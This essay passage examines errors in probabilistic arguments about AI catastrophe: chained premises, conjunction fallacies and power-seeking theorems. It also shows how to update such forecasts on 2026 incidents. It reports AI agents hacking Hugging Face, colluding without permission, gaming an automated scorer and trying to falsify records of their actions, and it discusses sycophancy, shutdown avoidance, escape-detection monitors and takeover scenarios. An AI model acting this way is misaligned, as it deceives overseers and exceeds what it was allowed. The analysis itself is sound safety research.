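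This second correction is less certain because their definition of the $25 includes training, but the calculation behind the 16% covers only the cost of running a trained system. If the 16% leaves out training, the expensive cases are still possible and the 46% doesn't need correcting. With both corrections, the total would be about 1.8%, still far below the judges' range. So most of the disagreement is about the first three steps, whose combined probability is only 3.8%.

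Those three steps look weaker now than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave several reasons that year to doubt that the algorithms would arrive in time, including that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had little ability to plan, reflect or search. As of late 2026, AI agents do all three during long tasks.

For the learning step, they argued that people acquire most skills through decades of trying things one at a time, and that an AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human can. A commenter in the same forum discussion objected that AI systems already learned mostly in parallel. AI's success at programming supports the commenter, at least for work done on a computer. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and it did not need decades of practice to learn how. The soufflé argument may still apply to physical skills that are hard to simulate.

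The 16% for costs depends mainly on how much computation an AGI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered ten possibilities equally likely, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a human brain's computation to more than a hundred thousand times as much as a brain's. They estimated that matching one brain would take between 100,000 and a million of the best chips of 2023. No company devotes that many chips to a single coding assistant, so programming must need much less computation than they estimated for a brain. Other kinds of work could need more, but the ten possibilities no longer look equally likely.

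Better software helps less with the steps that involve robots, chips and power. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and a nuclear power plant about a decade. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a clever design doesn't remove these delays.

As an illustration, if the first three steps now had probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% and the other seven were unchanged, the total would be 3.7%, more than nine times the original. Making both conditioning corrections as well would raise it to about 17%. Reaching even 10%, which the paper calls surprisingly hard, is hard only if one accepts most of the original figures.

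Even if 0.4% were correct, it would be the probability that AI transforms the economy by 2043, not the probability of a catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognize that a superintelligent system might destroy humanity through a single exceptional feat, such as designing a virus, in which case its hourly cost would be irrelevant. They set such scenarios aside because the contest defined AGI in terms of cheap labor, yet they conclude that the fundamental problems of alignment and existential risk "are not going to press down on us within the next twenty years." This doesn't follow from their argument. They think AGI that is intelligent but too expensive to replace most workers is a realistic possibility before 2043, and such a system could meet Carlsmith's definition of one capable of seeking power. They make the second mistake Yudkowsky describes, because a disaster may not need all ten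 of the steps required to transform the economy.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

The argument from checkpoints reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. According to the Noema essay, AI systems cannot maintain themselves, because people supply their energy, chips and networks. A superintelligent system would presumably understand this and want to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could survive without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chipmaking. The path to such an economy would be long, and people could intervene at each major step. They could also refuse to build more data centers or to give AI systems control of weapons.

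*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this as a formal argument: a dangerous superintelligence can arise only after humanity passes several checkpoints, and people have an opportunity to intervene at each, so they can prevent the disaster. The paper cites shorter versions from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one," and from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

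The conclusion is about what people can do, but forecasting requires estimating what they will probably do. Someone who gives each of five checkpoints a 50% chance of stopping the disaster will calculate only a 3% chance that all five fail. If the checkpoints fail for a common reason, this repeats Silver's mistake of multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. For example, if competition leads companies to ignore the first warning, they will probably still face that competition at the second.

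Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoints before and after superintelligence exists separately, and they think intervention is unlikely to work at the later ones. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places in case someone tried to shut it down. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

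This reply is persuasive for a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every area, which is how they define superintelligence. But people might first encounter a dangerous system that is much weaker and can still be shut down. It does not address that case, which is the one that defenders of checkpoints depend on for their argument.

To stop before building a dangerous superintelligence, people would have to recognize the danger and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, researchers don't understand well how their systems work, and companies have a financial motive to play down the risk. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading lab paused. This is some evidence that coordination is hard, but weaker evidence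 about what would happen after a frightening accident, because the labs were responding only to a letter.

The Noema argument is also mainly about extinction. An AI system that needs people to run mines and power stations has a reason to keep some of them alive, but it doesn't need to leave them in charge. This dependence on people is therefore a better argument against extinction than against takeover.

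Checkpoints can still be useful in a forecast if forecasters treat them as steps and give each a probability. If a critic says AI cannot destroy humanity without a fully automated supply chain, others can ask whether such a supply chain is necessary, when it might exist, and whether anyone would stop it from being built.

### Naming the weak step

Calling an argument a slippery slope doesn't identify the doubtful step, so it is much less informative than a specific objection, such as one about supply chains. If the critic objects only that the argument has several steps, the same objection applies just as well to the critic's own side.

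*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Most conclusions rested on four to seven premises. Pessimistic conclusions averaged 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, so the optimists' arguments were almost as long. These counts include background facts and definitions, so they don't measure how many events have to happen. The data come from a single podcast, but they suggest that both sides make multi-step arguments.

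Koçak and colleagues compare the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that catastrophic risks are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. They find that the two agree about the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun's reasons include that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them.

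Readers can test each of those reasons against a particular step. LeCun's point about breakthroughs, for example, is mainly a reason to doubt that one system could overpower everyone else. A critic who found it convincing might lower Carlsmith's fifth premise, complete disempowerment, from 40% to 10%, which would reduce his overall estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%. A defender could reply that several misaligned systems might cooperate, or that the assistants might share the same flaws.

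The weak step is sometimes hard to name because the speaker has not stated it, and the critic can then fairly ask for the missing premise. In the podcast study, about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims implicit.

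## Errors that make catastrophe look too likely

Spelling out the missing links in an argument makes it easier to check. But it can also lead to the conjunction fallacy, in which extra detail makes the conclusion seem more likely even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

### Vivid scenarios

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it. Training helped only partly, since 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake in a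 similar test.

Another of their experiments is closer to the AI debate. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Some people read only about an outcome, and others read about the same outcome with a possible cause. There were three questions. Students answered one about a flood, and participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, answered the other two.

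| Outcome | Added cause | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

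Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to judge how likely both are to happen. A break in relations would have been fairly likely if Russia had invaded Poland, and this raised people's estimates of the chance that both would happen.

A story about AI can have the same effect. Suppose someone predicts that by 2040 an AI system will copy itself out of a laboratory, make a fortune through fraud, and pay unsuspecting technicians to build a virus that kills most people. A reader who thinks "with that much money it could do it" has judged only the last step. The whole story can't be more likely than the plain claim that an AI system will kill most people by 2040.

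However, these experiments don't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Forecasters who had not thought of Poland may have put the chance of a diplomatic break too low. Someone who reads a scenario and sees a route to disaster they had overlooked should raise their estimate for disaster overall. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate a probability.

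### Judging a chain by feel

People overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, even without a story to distract them. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, putting each marble back after drawing it. Most preferred this bet to a simple 50% bet, although its chance of winning was only about 48%. Most also preferred the 50% bet to a 52% chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red. Their judgments of the whole series stayed too close to the probability of a single draw.

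This is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint that chains come out too improbable, because the two errors come from different procedures. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the probability of each draw and judged the series by feel, whereas Silver guessed the probability of each stage and multiplied. Multiplying removes the bias that Bar-Hillel found but keeps any errors in the guesses. Suppose a chain has six steps, each with a true conditional probability of 80%, so that the whole chain has a 26% chance. Someone who judges the whole chain by feel might say 60%, while someone who gives each step a cautious 60% and multiplies will get less than 5%.

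People can overestimate or underestimate the probability that every step in a chain will happen, depending on how they reach their answer. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that experience with the component events made people's estimates track the true combined probabilities better, but the estimates were still too high. An AI expert who understands every step could therefore still overestimate the probability of the whole chain.

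A particular pessimist may not have made this mistake, though. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that people commit the conjunction fallacy at rates of 80% or more for some events and very rarely for others. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description of Linda's personality, almost everyone answered correctly.

The bias against "at least one" events can also make catastrophe look too unlikely. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two. A person with this habit could overrate each detailed story about an AI disaster and still underrate the chance that at least one disaster will happen.

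### Listing everything that has to go right

Pessimists can commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse by listing many things that must all go right for humanity to survive. One such argument starts from the observation that developers can find and correct mistakes while AI systems are weaker than people. Once the systems are stronger, a single mistake could be fatal, so developers must get everything right at the first attempt. Suppose that 24 things change between the two situations, and that developers have a 95% chance of handling each one. Their chance of handling all 24 is

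0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%.

If the true chance of handling all 24 is 90%, each condition must have a probability of about 99.6%, given the earlier ones. Few people would be willing to give 24 estimates that high. If they choose 95% each time, which sounds generous, they will estimate the risk at 71% instead of 10%.

The conditions may also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that good behavior carries over well to new situations. If it does, developers have a 99.9% chance of handling each change, and otherwise they have a 51% chance. The overall chance of handling each change is still 95%, but the chance of handling all 24 is now about 88%.

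A long list of problems can make a task look harder than it is. One training process taught image generators to handle hands, birds, composition and color, though a skeptic could once have argued that nobody could solve so many problems at once.

A pessimist can reasonably reply that developers did not solve those problems at the first attempt. Early image generators made terrible pictures, and their developers could keep trying because a bad picture does hardly any harm. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Their record on smaller problems is some evidence. If they usually prevent problems, a long series of successes becomes more believable. If they mostly repair problems afterward, the 24 conditions deserve lower probabilities, because developers might not get the chance to repair a fatal problem.

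Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is very pessimistic about AI, gives an even simpler example while criticizing an optimist, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He had also recommended taking "the outside view" on each step, which in practice meant relying on a general sense of uncertainty.

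Harms applies the same method to survival. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. A forecaster who gets to 2093 knows nothing in particular about that year, and might casually say 99%. Doing this for all 100 years gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

as the chance that AI kills everyone, although the forecaster has not considered any evidence about AI.

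The main fault is that 99% cannot be right for every year if the forecaster is unsure how dangerous the world is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI poses a 2% risk every year and a 50% chance that it poses none. The risk in the first year is 1%, as before. But each year of survival is evidence for the safer possibility, so by 2093 the yearly risk has fallen to about 0.4%. The risk over the whole century is 43% rather than 63%. Different starting risks would give a different answer, so the forecaster has to think about what the risks are and whether they will last.

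### Long lists of dangers

Pessimists may also list many ways that things could go wrong. If they add up the probabilities without subtracting the overlaps, the total will be too high. But a list can inflate an estimate even when none of the items overlap.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains how. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the rule. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

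P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s, the "support," is how strong the evidence for a hypothesis seems. Unpacking a hypothesis, which means listing the cases it includes, usually increases its support. The list may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or just draw more attention to them.

Experts make this error too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one outcome. The average estimates were 14% that he would die in the hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live for one to ten years, and 69% that he would live for more than ten. Exactly one of these must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Adding up different people's estimates for different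 AI disasters could exaggerate the total in the same way.

People's probabilities for competing possibilities can add up to more than 100%, especially when the evidence fits all of them. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people about one course a student had taken and asked them to estimate the probability that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. The four estimates added up to more than 100% for all but seven participants. The totals were higher when the course fitted all four majors fairly well, as statistics did, than when it was unusual for a social scientist, like French literature. News that AI is becoming more capable similarly fits a future in which AI seizes power, one in which a dictator uses it, and one in which it cures most diseases. Somebody who considers these futures one at a time may raise the probability of each, but they can't all become more likely if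 they are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

One remedy is to describe the ways to avoid disaster in as much detail as the dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives "disaster" a support of 1 and "no disaster" a support of 4, and so puts the chance of disaster at 20%. Reading a list of dangers raises the support for disaster to 1.8 and the estimate to 31%. If an equally detailed list of ways to avoid disaster then raises the support for "no disaster" to 7.2, the estimate returns to 20%. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail.

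But adding a real cause to a list can correct an estimate that was too low. In the fault-tree experiments, people neglected causes that were missing from the list. A longer list can also be less convincing. The psychologist Wisniewski and colleagues found that mentioning an unrepresentative example could make a category seem less likely, so a pessimist who includes swarms of microscopic robots on a list of dangers might make disaster seem less likely.

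### From "could" to "will"

Arguments about AI often start with what a system could do, or would have a reason to do, and end with what it will do. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

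Thorstad calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the leading arguments don't establish it. Some of those arguments are mathematical. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved several theorems suggesting that, for most goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach one of two final states, A or B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four, or two-thirds of the cases. With nine final states instead of two, staying on would be better in nine-tenths of the cases. The theorems extend this counting to agents that move through many states over time. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend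 to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks it too. He also objects that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown could explain why people would struggle to stop a system that was trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try to disempower them in the first place.

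The count also depends on how we describe the choices. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can never leave. With ten such states in the small example, one of them would have the highest reward in ten out of twelve cases, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that conclusion seems wrong because the sheep states are so similar, then counting states is not a good way to predict behavior.

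Finally, agents don't get their goals by shuffling rewards at random. There are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, so most rearrangements of Thorstad's values would favor a crime, but this doesn't mean Thorstad was likely to become a criminal. Similarly, a system trained on a great deal of human writing might be quite unlikely to end up with murderous values.

The best reply is that the danger does not depend on random goals. Developers train systems to finish tasks, and a system that has been shut down cannot finish any, so training could favor systems that avoid shutdown even if the counting argument fails. Researchers would still have to show that this happens in actual systems, and avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing control of the world.

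Defenders of Carlsmith can also reply that his argument does not need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, not that a wide range of agents would. Thorstad's unconditional wording also makes Carlsmith sound more confident in his premises than he is, since his estimates imply only a 13.5% overall chance that the fourth is true and a 5.4% chance of complete disempowerment. Showing that nobody has established these claims therefore does not refute someone who considers both unlikely, but it is a much stronger objection to anyone nearly certain of disaster.

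Optimists can make the same leap from "could" to "will." Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. That is reasonable evidence against the old worry that an AI system would misunderstand its instructions by taking them far too literally. But a model can describe good conduct without being disposed to it. Harms points out that training on human approval made this same model sycophantic. Sycophancy is far less serious than mass murder, but it shows that a model's answers about hypothetical cases are weak evidence of how it will behave.

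### Elastic words

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists more than a dozen gaps in the usual argument. Several involve a word that changes meaning between steps, as "misaligned" can.

"Goal-directed" is probably the most important ambiguous term in these arguments. Companies want systems that pursue goals because such systems need less supervision. But the dangerous kind of system takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal, and would therefore seek control of nearly everything. Grace describes a range that starts with an ordinary thermostat and continues through a system that controls the windows intelligently to one, near the far end, that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Customers might well prefer something in the middle, since a system near the far end would be hard to direct safely.

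A shift like this hides a missing step. Suppose there is a 95% chance that companies build systems that are goal-directed in the modest sense, and a 50% chance of disaster if they build ones that are goal-directed in the extreme sense. Multiplying these gives 47.5%. But if the modest kind has only a 30% chance of leading to the extreme kind, multiplying all three gives about 14%. One can find the missing step by replacing the word with its full definition everywhere it appears.

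A defender of the basic argument can answer that the middle of the range may not be stable. A company whose agents take more initiative could win customers from its rivals, and even a moderately goal-directed system might be dangerous if it controlled enough. AI agents now carry out long tasks, whereas in 2022, when Grace wrote, the best-known AI products mostly produced text or images on request. But commercial success shows only that people want some goal-directedness, not the extreme kind.

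The meaning of "superintelligent" can change in the same way. It may mean "somewhat smarter than the smartest person" when somebody argues that such a system is coming, and "stronger than all of humanity" when they argue that nobody could stop it. Grace objects that people owe most of their power to society rather than to their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

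One reply is that AI systems need not work alone. A developer can run many copies of a system, and the copies can share what they learn. Grace agrees that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. This reply can make the argument work, but it adds a premise about how many copies there will be and whether they will cooperate against people.

Pessimists and optimists can also misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "aligned." In Harms's account, Bentham's Bulldog thinks models like Claude are already aligned, while Harms thinks no existing AI is. But Harms sets a very high standard for "true alignment," which includes rejecting what people want when it conflicts with the interests of their more enlightened selves. Hardly any person meets that standard reliably, and an AI's failure to meet it is not enough to show that it would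 kill anyone.

Grace also tests the whole argument by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and they can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to destroy humanity. A defender can reply that corporations are made of people, who may refuse to carry out a terrible plan or may report it to the police. That seems right, but the defender then has to add this difference to the argument and show that AI systems could carry out such a plan without human help.

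### Who has to prove what

If every step in an AI risk argument is necessary, a critic can defeat the argument by refuting just one. Some defenders of such arguments mistakenly expect critics to refute them all.

The demand is fairer when the defender has described several separate routes to disaster, since closing one leaves the others open. But the defender must first give some evidence for each route, or they could invent new ones faster than anyone could answer them.

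Critics can also demand too much. Thorstad is right that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim and needs a correspondingly strong argument, but the claim that catastrophe has a 5% chance is much weaker and needs less support. When an argument for disaster fails, people should give up only the confidence they gained from it. Someone who raised their estimate from 5% to 20% because of the power-seeking theorems, and then accepted Thorstad's objections, should return to 5%, not zero.

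Harms calls it "insane" to criticize an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive. That is a fair reply to someone who treats unproven claims as false, but Harms was defending Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sounds as if the evidence were conclusive. Harms says their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and thinks a non-expert who is as pessimistic as they are after reading this one short book has probably made a mistake. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" but does not see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

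## Revising the chain as events come in

Some of the events in Carlsmith's forecast have since begun to happen. When a step in a chain happens, its probability becomes 1 and it drops out of the multiplication. The later probabilities were estimated on the assumption that the step would happen, so they stay the same unless the way it happened gives a reason to change them.

The traveler who had a 6% chance of sleeping at the airport can use this rule on landing. If the first flight is late, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. But the 50% chance of missing the connection was an average over all late arrivals. If the plane lands ten minutes late, that chance may be only 10%, which makes the total 4%, lower than before the trip even though the first step came true. If it lands three hours late, the chance of missing the connection may be 95% and the total 38%.

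### The first two premises

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to build them. Setting both at 100% leaves

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 9.9%.

His 2021 figures gave a 52% chance that both premises would hold, which would raise his estimate to 9.9%, and a 48% chance that at least one would fail, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe through this chain to zero. The weighted average is his original 5.1%, so this increase does not show that AI is more dangerous than he thought.

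Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) illustrates the pattern with a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Your risk of death starts at 8%. You will probably see no sign, so you should expect the risk to rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

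Such increases have a limit. A consistent forecaster cannot see more than a 50% chance that an estimate will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Suppose someone puts the risk at one in five million and thinks capable AI is more likely than not. The arrival of such AI alone can raise their estimate to at most one in 2.5 million. If their estimate rises to 1% instead, they have either seen something very surprising or never believed the first figure.

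Carlsmith found a problem of this kind in his own report. His 5% implied that once APS systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. On reflection he expected to be more frightened than that, so he raised his estimate. This corrected his conditional probabilities and didn't require any step to come true. If we take his later figure as 10%, treating the first two premises as true gives a result higher than 9.9%. The result is about 19% if the whole increase belongs to the last four premises.

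Some of the best public evidence on whether to treat them as true comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided long projects among themselves, so they clearly made and carried out plans. They also reasoned about how an automated scorer would judge them, but that falls short of understanding what they would gain from power over people, which is the third property in Carlsmith's definition.

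However, the first premise requires only that somebody can build qualifying systems by 2070, not that the agents of 2026 qualify. If a forecaster is 90% sure that both premises already hold, and otherwise keeps Carlsmith's 52% for them, the chain's total probability is 9.4%, so arguing about the definition makes little difference.

The second premise also looks strong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by pausing some training and slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping." Companies that continue after such failures presumably have strong reasons to do so.

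The timing also affects the later premises. If APS systems arrive more than 40 years before the deadline, researchers have had less time to work on alignment, and the later steps have more years in which to happen. If that raises the probability of the third premise to 50% and the fourth to 75%, the total is about 14%. On the other hand, developers are learning from systems that people can still shut down. If that instead lowers the third premise to 30% and the fourth keeps its earlier estimate, the total is 7.4%.

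### Two effects of a warning shot

A warning shot is evidence that alignment is hard, which raises the estimated probability of catastrophe, but it can also lower that estimate by prompting people to prevent something worse.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that incidents like those of 2026 are three times as likely if Carlsmith's third premise is true as if it is false. His 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60. Multiplying by three gives 120 to 60, or a probability of 67%. With the first two premises settled, that alone would raise the total from 9.9% to 16.5%. Now suppose that the incidents also make people so much more careful that the chance of failures growing past correction, the fifth premise, falls from 40% to 25%. The total is then

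67% × 65% × 25% × 95% ≈ 10.3%,

which is almost where it started. Other inputs give quite different answers:

| How much likelier the incidents are if alignment is hard | Fifth premise stays at 40% | Falls to 25% | Falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 9.9% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 times | 12.4% | 7.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 times | 16.5% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| 10 times | 21.5% | 13.4% | 5.4% |

Someone who says only that an incident "proves the danger" or "shows that the system works" has considered just one of the two effects.

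The first effect depends on the ratio, and even an alarming incident can have a ratio close to one. If an incident were 90% likely when alignment is hard and 80% likely when it is easy, seeing one would raise the 40% only to 43%. Companies now run so many agents, often on tasks that involve attacking computers, that some incidents would probably happen even if alignment were fairly easy.

The second effect could lead us to count the same response twice, because Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise already allows for warning shots and people's responses to them. Only a response that is better or worse than he expected should change his figures. The fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, so the early precautions evidently weren't enough. It may therefore make more sense to lower the probability of the fourth premise than the fifth's. Cutting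 the fourth from 65% to about 41% and leaving the fifth at 40% gives the same 10.3%.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that people should worry if early AI agents lied to humans, broke out of contained environments, got unauthorized access to resources or manipulated their rewards. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did most of these things. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and that they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. This is evidence for the third premise, but passing a test is a much narrower aim than taking power from people. The investigation was also limited because OpenAI set its scope, the data missed a small part of the activity, and the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

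The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations during a cyber test with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved this way.

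Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* gives a milder account of some of its own incidents. Claude's actions were misaligned, but it kept to the exercises it had been given and sometimes tried to stop. It did not coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Anthropic thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In one experiment, however, Anthropic reworded a transcript so that the setting looked more plainly real and less like a simulated exercise. Given this version, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked, so a belief that nothing real was at stake cannot fully explain its behavior.

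None of this comes close to satisfying the fourth premise. The damage was far below $1 trillion, and much of the behavior occurred in tests, while the premise is about deployed systems.

How far such events should move a forecast depends partly on what the forecaster expected. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander (2024) imagines someone who, before COVID, thought it equally likely that laboratory leaks caused a pandemic in 33% or 10% of decades, and so put the risk for the next decade at about 21%. Proof that COVID came from a laboratory should raise that only to 27.5%, and anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 21%. But Alexander accepts that an event can justify a bigger change if it reveals a flaw in the forecaster's worldview.

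Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had that experience. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five points on which the facts contradicted Cotra's assumptions, including the number of agents, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to manipulate records. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." This does not mean that a takeover is more than 50% likely, since the rest of the way could be much harder. According to one commenter, Cotra later clarified that the prediction for the next six months was only that agents would be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Another commenter suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. That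 seems plausible but not very comforting, because in Carlsmith's argument, power-seeking is also a means to other goals.

### How people responded

A response to an incident lowers the probability of a later premise only if it makes future failures less likely or easier to correct. Anthropic added a system, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It searched the records of its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited mistakes in the setup of their test environments but had not compromised any system outside them.

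Governments have also begun to act. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Lawsuits and fines could make carelessness more expensive, but nobody knows yet how either case will end.

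In his essay, Alexander explains why an event that teaches experts little can still provoke a large response. Many people may privately want stricter rules but doubt that others would support them, and a dramatic event gives them all a reason to act at the same time. Carlsmith similarly expected serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements.

He also gave three reasons not to rely on warning shots. First, noticing a problem does not solve it, and a fix may change only the behavior people can see. Training a system not to lie, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Much of the response so far concerns containment, which limits what a misaligned system can do without making it less misaligned. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings may become rarer even if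 the systems are no safer. Third, some developers may go ahead with systems they know to be unsafe. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have discussed it at the highest levels since the late 1960s, but emissions remain a problem.

Correction also depends on someone noticing the failure. AISI's security team discovered its incident after detecting unusual data transfers. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

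Cutting the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 25% seems a larger change than this evidence supports. If it were cut to 35% instead, and incidents were three times as likely when alignment is hard as when it isn't, the total would be about 14%. If incidents were only 1.5 times as likely, the total would be about 11%.

### What would lower the estimate

If an incident raises a forecaster's estimate that alignment is hard, the absence of incidents has to lower it. Suppose the chance of an incident by the end of 2026 is 90% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy. Seeing one raises the probability of hard alignment from 40% to 67%, and seeing none lowers it to about 9%. If the chances were 30% and 10%, seeing one would still raise it to 67%, but seeing none would lower it only to 34%. A forecaster can defend either set of figures, but should choose between them before knowing what happened.

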